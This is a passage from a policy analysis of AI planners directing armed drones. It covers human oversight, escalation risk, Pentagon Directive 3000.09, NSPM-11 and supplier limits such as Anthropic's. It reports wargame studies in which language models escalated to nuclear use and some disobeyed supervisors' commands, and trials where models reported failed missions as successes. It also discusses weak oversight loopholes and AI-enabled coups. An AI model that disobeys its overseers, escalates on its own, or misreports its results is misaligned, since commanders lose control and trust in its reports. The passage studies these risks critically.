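Sceptics think that even a well-designed check will become less effective in use. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argued in the institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* that a human in the loop is "not always a meaningful mitigation", because there is little reason to think people can catch every error. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) similarly argues that time pressure and complexity may leave human oversight of military AI more formal than meaningful. CSIS sees the same problem but supports more autonomy, partly because it believes human operators can't process the data or match the pace of future drone warfare.

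Others locate the problem in how organisations use the software. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, treats people's over-reliance on the technology as a greater risk than the technology itself. If they are right, the human check could be improved. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines accidents with cars, airliners and air defences, and recommends better training, design and procedures. The West Point result gives this view some support, as does Yan's finding that people who had to approve every action blocked more than those who set rules.

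Khlaaf's objection is strongest against anyone who treats approval as a guarantee. A check that catches half of the mistakes is still worth having, but an army should not accept a riskier planner because it expects a tired officer to catch its mistakes. The sceptics are almost certainly right when an officer has six seconds per request, but their case is weaker when the officer has only a few strikes to review, good pictures and the authority to say no. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase does not set a minimum time for each decision.

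*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep reviewers alert. Organisations could rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge its output. They could also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when that output is approved. In a headquarters, the officer who approves strikes would then not report to a commander who counts how many targets the unit hits. These measures all take people and time, which armies hope to save by connecting a planner to drones.

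The same proposals include tracking how often reviewers accept the machine's output as they grow tired. That rate alone can mislead. If an officer approves 200 strikes in a row, the planner may have been right every time, or the officer may have stopped reading. An exercise could tell these apart by slipping in ten requests that the organisers know to be wrong, such as a strike on a school bus or on coordinates from an old map. If the officer approves eight of them, the army learns, before it uses the check for armed drones, that the check catches about one mistake in five.

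## Does faster decision-making win wars or widen them?

Supporters of autonomous warfare argue that armies will not have time for human checks on an AI planner. A force that plans and acts sooner than its enemy can win battles it would otherwise lose. But the same speed could turn a mistake or a small clash into a larger war before political leaders know what has happened.

### Why armies want to be faster

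The idea that the quicker side wins is much older than AI. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and later an influential military thinker, described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The side that completes the cycle sooner has what soldiers call the initiative. It keeps changing the situation, so its enemy's decisions are out of date before anyone can carry them out.

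Suppose a missile launcher fires and drives away 15 minutes later. At the speeds recorded in DASH-2, human staff would take about 16 minutes to draft options, too long to catch the launcher, while an AI tool would take about eight seconds. If an officer then spent two minutes checking the chosen option and the return missile flew for five, it would arrive after just over seven minutes, while the launcher was still there. Almost all the time saved comes from drafting the options faster. Removing the officer's check would help only against a launcher that left between about five and seven minutes after firing.

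CSIS analysts Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande compare the first country to build orchestration software for autonomous warfare with the first to build a nuclear weapon, because they argue it would gain a comparable advantage in "speed, scale, and tempo". The comparison is probably too strong. Ukraine and Russia already use software of this kind, and it has not given either of them a decisive victory. The Iran war was also still going on more than a month after it began, despite fast targeting.

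Bondar and Mande also want to spare soldiers. On 2 April 2026 the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran, and the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people. An uncrewed jet would not have needed a rescue. This is a good reason to buy uncrewed aircraft, but a person on the ground could still give them orders.

Their most urgent argument is that rivals will not wait. "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture," they write, because Russia learns from every battle in which it uses autonomous drones. They are right that avoiding the technology also carries risk. But they recommend experiments on American training grounds that carefully measure where the software fails. That supports testing a planner much more than connecting one to weapons in a war.

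Officials in Moscow and Beijing can make the same argument. If each government fields a system early because it expects the others to, they may all end up relying on software they don't trust.

### Jamming and the distant planner

CSIS calls the link to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed vehicles share. If jamming, hills or distance breaks the link, most of them crash or drift off course. This weakness is the strongest technical argument for autonomy, but it supports putting software on the vehicle, not connecting the vehicle to a planner in a headquarters, because jamming would cut off the planner too.

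Supporters of a distant planner can reply that orders need far less bandwidth than live video, so they may get through a brief gap in the jamming when video can't. The planner could then keep directing the drones, but the officer wouldn't be able to see what the drones see, and the planner would be working from old reports.

Before take-off, the planner could instead write a plan with several branches, such as searching the quarry if the wood is empty. Each drone would store the plan and follow the right branch without radio contact. A person can read and approve all the branches before the drones leave, so this answer to jamming works at degree 2.

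### The money and the new command

The Pentagon is already acting on the case for autonomy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which helps run the orchestrator contest, started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much, although Congress decides how much to approve.

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which a four-star officer will lead, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In April he had promised Congress only a "sub-unified command", which would have been part of an existing command. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component. Yeni Şafak's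 *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth used the same speech to ask Congress for $350 billion in new defence spending.

The command does not exist yet. Hegseth has given his staff until 1 October 2027 to prepare it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). The president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and Hegseth may need new legislation to get the budget and purchasing powers he wants. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command, with narrower purchasing powers, in its draft defence bill.

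Hegseth's main argument is about a different kind of speed from Boyd's. He says war is changing faster than the Pentagon's process for supporting it, and he wants engineers and front-line units to develop and modify equipment together. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, he says the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". Such adaptation takes days or months. An army could replace a jammed radio within a week and still let an officer spend two minutes on each strike, so creating the new command is not in itself a decision to connect AI planners to weapons.

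Some of the plans do bring that decision closer. Hegseth intends to test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous "fires" (artillery and missiles) by fiscal year 2028.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave the best-known warning about speed in *Army of None* (2018). He compared a war between automated forces to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, trading programs reacted to a large automated sale and then to one another. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of that within minutes, and soon recovered most of the loss. Nobody had intended the crash, and Scharre feared a "flash war" could start the same way.

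Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait, each with drones under a planner at degree 4. One planner sends its drones closer to a ship to identify it. The other navy's software classifies this as an attack and jams the drones. The first planner's rules treat jamming as a hostile act and allow a strike on the jammer, so the planner orders one. Both systems have followed their rules, yet together they have started a battle. Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own system, because each keeps its rules secret.

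The comparison with markets exaggerates the speed of most fighting. A computer can sell shares in a fraction of a second, but a drone has to fly to its target. Suppose each strike takes ten minutes to arrive, an AI planner needs three seconds to decide on a reply, and the two governments need two hours to agree on a ceasefire. The automated forces would exchange about 12 strikes in that time, compared with ten if an officer on each side took two minutes to make each decision.

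Human approval therefore hardly slows this exchange, but it gives someone the chance to end it. If each officer had a one in ten chance of deciding not to strike back, the chance that someone would hold back within ten decisions would be 65%. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he said was ten minutes away. He had asked how many people it would kill, and judged 150 deaths out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. Software with a rule to strike any battery that fires on an American aircraft would have carried out the strike without weighing the deaths.

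The comparison fits better when the two sides are already close. Ships within missile range of each other may have only a minute or two between attacks, and cyberattacks have no flight time.

Markets have safeguards that war lacks. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in an important futures market helped stop the fall, and the exchanges later cancelled many of the most extreme trades. Scharre pointed out that war has no referee who can stop both sides. Nobody can cancel a strike afterwards either. Each country could program its own forces to stop after a set number of exchanges of fire, but it would risk the enemy not stopping.

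### Early tests with language models

Simple rules that interact badly are enough to start a flash war. A language model adds the risk that the model itself will escalate, which researchers have tested by having models play governments in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early experiment, which used models that are now long out of date. Each of five models played all eight fictional countries in separate simulations lasting 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a nuclear attack.

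The researchers scored each action from -2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All five models escalated at the start, and none of them significantly reduced tensions over the 14 days. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in about 0.2% of their actions in the scenario that began without a conflict, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7%.

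These results depend partly on the scoring. Military posturing counts for 4 points, so a country that takes one peaceful step and one threatening step scores 2, which looks like mild escalation. No people played the same game, so it is unclear whether human governments would have scored lower. Rivera and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept and warned that different instructions might have changed the results.

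Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested that possibility in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* by repeating part of the experiment with one small model from the French company Mistral. When they told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Reducing the randomness of its answers lowered the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature.

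Their result is good news for a careful user, but it also means a few words can change how aggressively a model acts. A commander in a hurry could leave those words out, or add others that have the opposite effect. The calmer versions still escalated somewhat, and the researchers did not measure whether those versions achieved their countries' aims. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, so the problem is not limited to old or small ones. Some of the 12 disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes.

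### Language models against human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, provided the missing human comparison. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. A large group of Chinese militia boats faced an American aircraft carrier and its escorts. Halfway through the game, a new AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crews, and the teams had to recommend a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately by simulating whole teams of advisers.

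The models behaved more like the experts than Rivera's results might suggest. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon choose its targets.

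Other differences are more worrying. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid an escalating crisis. Adding them to the instructions made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese boats, despite the third priority. Describing all the simulated advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference with any model. The advisers' discussions also contained almost no disagreement, so a commander who asked a model to simulate a debate would learn little about the case against a plan.

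Of the human teams that began with de-escalation, 65% chose aggressive actions after the misfire, compared with 73% for GPT-4 and 86% for GPT-4o. The gap between the human teams and GPT-4 is within the margin of error. The experts also knew they were in a game, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaned towards an American point of view. The study gives militaries reason to distrust a model's advice in a crisis, but it does not show that people would reliably avoid escalation.

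### Newer models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in a much harsher setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

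At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. Threats of a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland, occurred in 76%. The rates differed between models:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
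| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, through simulated accidents |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Threats also seldom led the other side to de-escalate. After a move at the nuclear level, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

The rules partly explain this aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action each turn generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a model that made a concession would usually have lost ground. The instructions also described one leader as a risk-taker, and in some scenarios the models were told that the opportunity might never return. No humans played for comparison, and Payne admits that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The 95% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often these models would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis.

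The effect of deadlines matters more for military planners. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But military orders usually have deadlines, and a planner that showed restraint in tests without them might behave quite differently when it had to destroy a target by noon.

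Payne also included accidents. Each action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was unintended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way. A planner that misreads an order and sends drones across a border creates the same problem, because the country under attack cannot tell that it was a mistake.

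In all these simulations, models act as national leaders, which is a different job from assigning drones. As Payne points out, nobody is proposing that language models make nuclear decisions. A planner with a fixed list of drone commands can't launch a nuclear weapon, and one that can send drones only to one valley has few ways to widen a war. The simulations are best read as a warning against letting a planner decide where the war is fought or what kinds of target it may attack.

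### Why small forces might make coups easier

Automation also reduces the number of people who have to obey an order. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could remove an old protection against the seizure of power. Anyone who wants to take over a country by force has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

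A drone swarm contains nobody who could refuse in this way. If one supervisor can direct an attack that now takes hundreds of people, a plotter has to win over far fewer people. A direct connection would also remove the staff officers who read orders and pass them on, any of whom might object or warn someone. But a human check is no protection if the plotter is the person who approves the orders, so the number of independent people who must agree matters more than how directly the planning system is connected to the weapons.

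The danger is still speculative. Drones need mechanics, fuel and ammunition, and holding a capital city requires police and officials as well as weapons. Other parts of the armed forces might resist, and a legitimate government could use its own drones to defend itself. These obstacles would shrink if machines did more of the supporting work or if one organisation controlled most of the drones.

CSIS's proposals could reduce one form of this risk and increase another. Bondar and Mande want the military to own a single orchestration system that works with every service's drones, arguing that something so important should not depend on the decisions of a company's chief executive. But anyone who gained control of that system could command the drones of the entire armed forces. One safeguard would be to require approval from two people in separate chains of command before armed drones could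 operate inside the country. This rule would do little to slow decisions in a war abroad.

### Where speed is least dangerous

A fast decision carries little risk of escalation if it gives the enemy no new reason to retaliate and a mistake does limited damage. Defence against incoming missiles gives the enemy little new reason to retaliate. Speed is also easiest to justify there, because a missile may arrive before an officer can read a report. The following ranking is a judgement based on these two conditions.

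| Use of speed | Why time matters | What a mistake could do | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down incoming missiles and drones | They may arrive within seconds or minutes | Hit a friendly or civilian aircraft | Lowest, if the software can attack only uncrewed objects |
| Moving one's own forces out of danger | The next attack may be on its way | Leave a position undefended, or look like preparation for an attack | Low |
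| Striking the launcher that has just fired | It may leave within minutes | Kill people near the wrong vehicle | Moderate, and higher if the launcher is in another country |
| Choosing new targets in an existing battle | Targets move | Kill civilians or allied troops | High |
| Attacking a new country, a government or nuclear forces | Seldom a matter of seconds | Start or widen a war | Highest |

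Missile defence can still go badly wrong, as it did with the Patriot batteries in 2003 and the *Vincennes* in 1988. Software can rule out many crewed aircraft by checking speed and flight path, because an airliner doesn't fly like a ballistic missile. Slow attack drones are harder to tell from small aircraft, so a human check is more necessary, and there is usually more time for one.

If a defence could stop most of a rival's nuclear missiles, the rival might fear that it could no longer retaliate after a first strike, and build more missiles or prepare to launch sooner. Protecting a ship, a base or a city against conventional missiles does not have this effect.

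None of this requires a language model, since air-defence systems have had automatic modes for decades. A planner would be more useful beforehand, when people have hours to check its work, for example in deciding where to place the batteries.

The decisions in the bottom row can usually wait for people too. A headquarters or government building will normally still be there in an hour, so an army loses little by letting political leaders decide whether to attack it.

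## What do US policy and AI companies' terms allow?

US policy does not forbid an AI planner from choosing targets for armed drones. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, sets conditions for autonomous weapons but bans none outright. It is unclear whether the directive covers a planner that picks targets while a separate machine carries the explosives. Some AI companies have set stricter limits than the government, and the Trump administration has pressured them to drop those limits.

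### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central rule in the Department of Defense's directive is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander who understands how a weapon finds its targets, and sends it into one valley for 20 minutes, has exercised some judgment in advance, even if nobody approves each attack.

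Other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy and look for unexpected behaviour. Operators need clear ways to switch functions on and off. The people responsible for the weapon must be able to audit and explain its technology and data.

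That last requirement would be hard to meet with a language model. Engineers can log every command a planner sends and every report it received beforehand, but the log shows what the model did more clearly than why it did it. The directive requires only an "appropriate" degree of transparency, so officials could decide that a log is enough.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before entering service. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must give the first approval, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. The officials check whether people can exercise judgment over the weapon, how it avoids hitting the wrong targets, how well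 it has performed in tests and whether it is legal.

An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions or types of target change beyond what the approval covers. This could matter a great deal for planners built on commercial models, because a replacement model may respond differently to the same order. The rule might also limit the "in-field learning" that the Pentagon wanted from companies in its Swarm Forge programme, because a swarm that began attacking types of target the officials had never considered would be outside its approval.

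### Exemptions, waivers and experiments

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior reviews. Autonomous weapons are also exempt if an operator supervises them, they attack only equipment, not people, and they are used for certain kinds of defense. These are defending bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and protecting drones on operations. The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

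A planner that sent interceptor drones to protect a swarm from enemy drones might therefore be exempt from senior review, as long as an officer could stop it. Exempt weapons must still meet the rules on testing and human judgment.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The other requirements would still apply, but the three officials who normally check them would not have to.

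Early design work can also go ahead before any review, because it comes before formal development. The second review is required only before fielding, which the directive defines as operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. A company can therefore show a drone choosing and destroying a truck on a test range without that review. Hegseth wants to test autonomous systems in combat where possible, which makes it harder to separate experiments from operational use. An attack on a real enemy is surely operational use, but someone could call it an experiment to try to avoid the second review.

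Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It cites no report that the military has fielded one, but notes that the Pentagon has never directly denied doing so. The directive would allow the three officials to approve such a weapon if they thought it met the conditions.

### How the rules apply to a planner

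The next table applies the 2023 text to each degree of connection, assuming the drones are armed and used to attack. The directive does not mention planners, so the table is an interpretation.

| Degree of connection | Is a senior review necessary? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | No, if staff select the targets | Staff may simply accept the planner's suggestions |
| 2. Translation of an approved order | No, if the order names particular targets or a specific group | An order to attack "any launcher" leaves the selection to software |
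| 3. Dispatch under a human veto | Yes, if the planner and drone count as one weapon system | The Pentagon may classify them separately |
| 4. Dispatch and replanning with no human step | Yes, on the same condition | A drone without a radio link can't ask the operator for help, so it may have to break off |

The doubt at degree 3 is the most serious. One Pentagon office could buy an attack drone that strikes only the coordinates it receives, and classify it as semi-autonomous. Another office could buy a planner and treat it as outside the directive because it carries no weapon. Each decision would look reasonable on its own. If a unit then connected the two, the planner could pick an object and the drone would destroy it, without any person having selected the target. Neither office would have asked for a senior review.

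The directive offers some protection against this. It calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Combatant commanders also need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. A commander who connected the drone to the planner would arguably need that approval, because the drone would no longer attack only targets that a person had selected. In unclear cases, officials can ask a working group from several Pentagon offices for advice.

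All of this depends on someone noticing that the connection has changed the weapon, and the change may be very small. A unit already using a planner at degree 2 could reach degree 3 by changing one setting from "wait for approval" to "notify the officer". The drone and most of the software would look the same.

### Two proposals for closing the gap

Bondar and Mande of CSIS want to treat the planning software itself as a weapon. Their definition of an autonomous weapon system would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits inside a munition or is the software that commands one. A planner at degree 3 or 4 would then need its own tests and reviews, whichever drones it used, which would solve the problem of the two offices.

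Their proposal is broader than the definition suggests, though. It depends on what the software is "capable of", so a planner might count as autonomous even while a commander kept it at degree 2. They also write that the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". Taken literally, this could include a program that ranks intelligence reports or chooses where a scout drone looks. Three senior officials couldn't review all such software carefully. The narrower test, whether software can select a target and start an attack without a person's approval, is much more workable.

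CSIS, which wants the military to adopt autonomous weapons faster, thinks the rules should follow the decision to strike, wherever that decision is made.

Just Security argues for clarifying definitions within the existing directive rather than overhauling it. In its main example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The order seems to name a specific target group, but if the drones then search for the tanks one by one, software has to decide which tanks belonged to that group.

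According to Just Security, this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside their search area. It would also be unclear how far the commander who approved the original attack was responsible for an unlawful strike. One possible rule would let the swarm attack only vehicles that it or another sensor had tracked continuously since the commander chose them. The drones would sometimes have to let real targets go, but it would be clear which vehicles the commander had approved for attack.

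Just Security also calls on the Pentagon to decide where AI agents that plan and carry out actions belong. It expects individual weapons to become parts of a larger network, which would make definitions based on single weapons harder to apply. Its view is similar to that of CSIS, but it does not propose a new definition.

A revised directive could use both ideas. The CSIS definition would help identify which software needs review, but it wouldn't settle how precisely a commander must describe a target. A planner that fully complies with the rules could still receive approval to attack a formation that no longer exists.

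### The order to update the directive

In NSPM-11, the memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. The memorandum doesn't prescribe new wording. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI systems that are reliable, controllable and respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A planner at degree 3 could meet that definition as long as its stop command worked, but one at degree 4 probably could not after losing radio contact.

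In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warned clients that the update could radically change American policy. The Pentagon had not yet published a new text, so this was a forecast.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He questioned whether anyone had properly analysed how the changes might put American forces at risk. He feared that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews would lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths.

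He also argued that if an American weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident. This is a strong argument against treating safety tests as a delay that only helps America's rivals, because a rival could gain more from causing one such accident than from shooting down several drones.

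Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. One was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems. Those systems would include a planner at degree 1, which the 2023 directive does not cover. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff assigned to study and reduce civilian harm.

No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 version is the latest available text. The Pentagon may have completed a revision without announcing it. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the new policy may stay secret.

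### Congress and the 2027 defence act

Congress could settle these questions by law, but it appears not to have finalised its defence act for fiscal year 2027 by early December. The House narrowly passed its bill, 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different bill. That bill went no further because Democrats objected to the level of spending and to the war with Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

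Staff from the two chambers began working out a compromise in September. By mid-November, a vote on it looked unlikely before December. The Legal 500 lists Iran, shipbuilding and share buybacks by defence companies among the main disputes, but not autonomous weapons. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections and have promised close oversight of Pentagon contracts, so the new Congress may take more interest in autonomous weapons.

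The Senate committee's most relevant provision, Section 917, would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. Greenberg Traurig reports that this command would have its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests. The provision would determine who develops and uses autonomous systems, but as described it would not change what a planner may do. If the command tested weapons it also planned to field, someone outside it would need to check the results.

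Even this provision may not survive. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House Armed Services Committee had doubts about the Pentagon's own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

The Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command anyway. In a memo of 30 November, it told staff to discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress by the end of the year and to nominate a commander by 7 January. Under the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no legislation. Vincent (2026) obtained the memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

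Congress has more immediate influence through funding. The budget request included $53.6 billion for the Pentagon's Drone Dominance initiative, but that money depends on a separate party-line bill, which Republicans had not agreed on by mid-November. A funding shortage could delay autonomous weapons, but it would not clarify the rules for them.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own guidelines?

A new definition will help only if someone applies it. In October, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on whether that happens. It surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically.

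Respondents from four of the ten projects said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles, and some projects were still at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest.

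The principles come from a nonbinding 2021 memo. Directive 3000.09 is stricter and requires monitoring of the weapons it covers. A planning system that officials class as ordinary software could therefore fall under the principles instead of the directive.

The division that helps teach the guidelines is also understaffed. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February only three of the posts were filled, and GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the others. If CSIS's definition brought dozens of planning tools under the directive, the Pentagon would need many more people able to examine them.

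### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

Companies can also limit how customers use their models. In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon called for an "AI-first" fighting force, KJZZ reported. It also ordered officials to add "any lawful use" language to contracts for AI services within 180 days. Under such a clause, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law permits.

No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The 2023 safeguards are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. A company that wanted to keep those safeguards would have to write them into its contract so that a later revision of the directive would not loosen them.

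Anthropic refused to accept the clause without exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, but he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon held that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

The administration responded in late February by banning Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of its products in defence contracts. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a supply-chain-risk designation made under a different law.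 Both rulings were provisional, and later decisions may have changed the legal position.

Anthropic's exception did not rule out all help with targeting. When the ban came, the Pentagon was using Claude in Maven, where it reportedly suggested targets for the war with Iran. The exception clearly rules out a planner that sends drones to attack at degree 4. It is less clear whether it rules out degree 3, because the Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even if an officer can stop it, while many people would not call that weapon "fully" autonomous.

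NSPM-11 later increased the pressure on all suppliers. The White House wants contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade AI that the military depends on, or materially change it without approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

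The memorandum itself is less explicit. A supplier could accept the ban on remote shutdown and still ask the Pentagon to promise by contract not to use a model for certain attacks, because that promise would not give the supplier a way to switch the model off.

The memorandum does not make clear whether the administration would accept a model that refuses certain orders. For example, a company might train its planner never to send an attack order without a person's approval. The company would be preventing a use, but openly, and the Pentagon could test the restriction before buying the planner.

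### What the companies offered in the drone contest

Suppliers set different limits on their involvement in the Pentagon's orchestrator contest. OpenAI reportedly confined its part to translating commanders' words into instructions for machines, while SpaceX and xAI took on the whole project. Anthropic also submitted a proposal, which suggests that it objected to particular uses of drones rather than to all work on them. Google withdrew after an internal ethics review.

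OpenAI's limit roughly corresponds to degree 2, but it covers only OpenAI's own model, not the rest of the system. A commander might say "stop anything that crosses the bridge", and OpenAI's model might translate this accurately. Another company's software could then decide that a bus counts as "anything" and send a drone to attack it. The system as a whole would have chosen the target without OpenAI breaking its promise.

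A complete withdrawal has a similar weakness. The contest continued without Google, which no longer bears responsibility for what the winning software does but also can no longer argue for a better design from the inside.

### Should a supplier set the limits?

The main argument against supplier limits is that they are undemocratic, because voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, but neither chooses a company's chief executive. A supplier that withdrew its model during a war could also leave soldiers without a tool they had trained to use. For similar reasons, CSIS wants the military to own its orchestration software, although private firms would build it.

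Suppliers know things about their products that a buyer may not. The maker of a jet engine sets limits on its temperature and speed, and nobody regards this as interference in defence policy. Amodei's argument about reliability is similar, and the available tests of planners support it. In Ramos Silva and Burke's trials, for instance, models reported about half of their failed missions as successes. A limit based on reliability should end if independent tests show that a planner can choose targets reliably, unless the company has an ethical reason to keep it.

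A limit that the supplier states before the sale is much easier to defend than a power to interfere afterwards. If a company says at the outset that its model must not be used to select targets, the Pentagon can buy another one, but it has no such choice if the company changes the model halfway through an operation. NSPM-11 rightly rules out hidden or remote controls of that kind.

Canceling all of a company's contracts under the same memorandum because of one stated limit would be harder to justify. It would discourage suppliers from admitting what their models do badly. The Pentagon could also end up choosing the companies most willing to accept its terms over those with the most reliable products.

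Competition weakens the limits that suppliers set. When the administration banned Anthropic, it could turn to other suppliers, so one company's refusal could delay a use but not prevent it. Only a public rule can bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself. Until such a rule clearly covers planners, the only written limit on what a planner is allowed to attack may be in a contract, and a company can drop that limit to win the next order.

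## What does the law of war require, and who is responsible?

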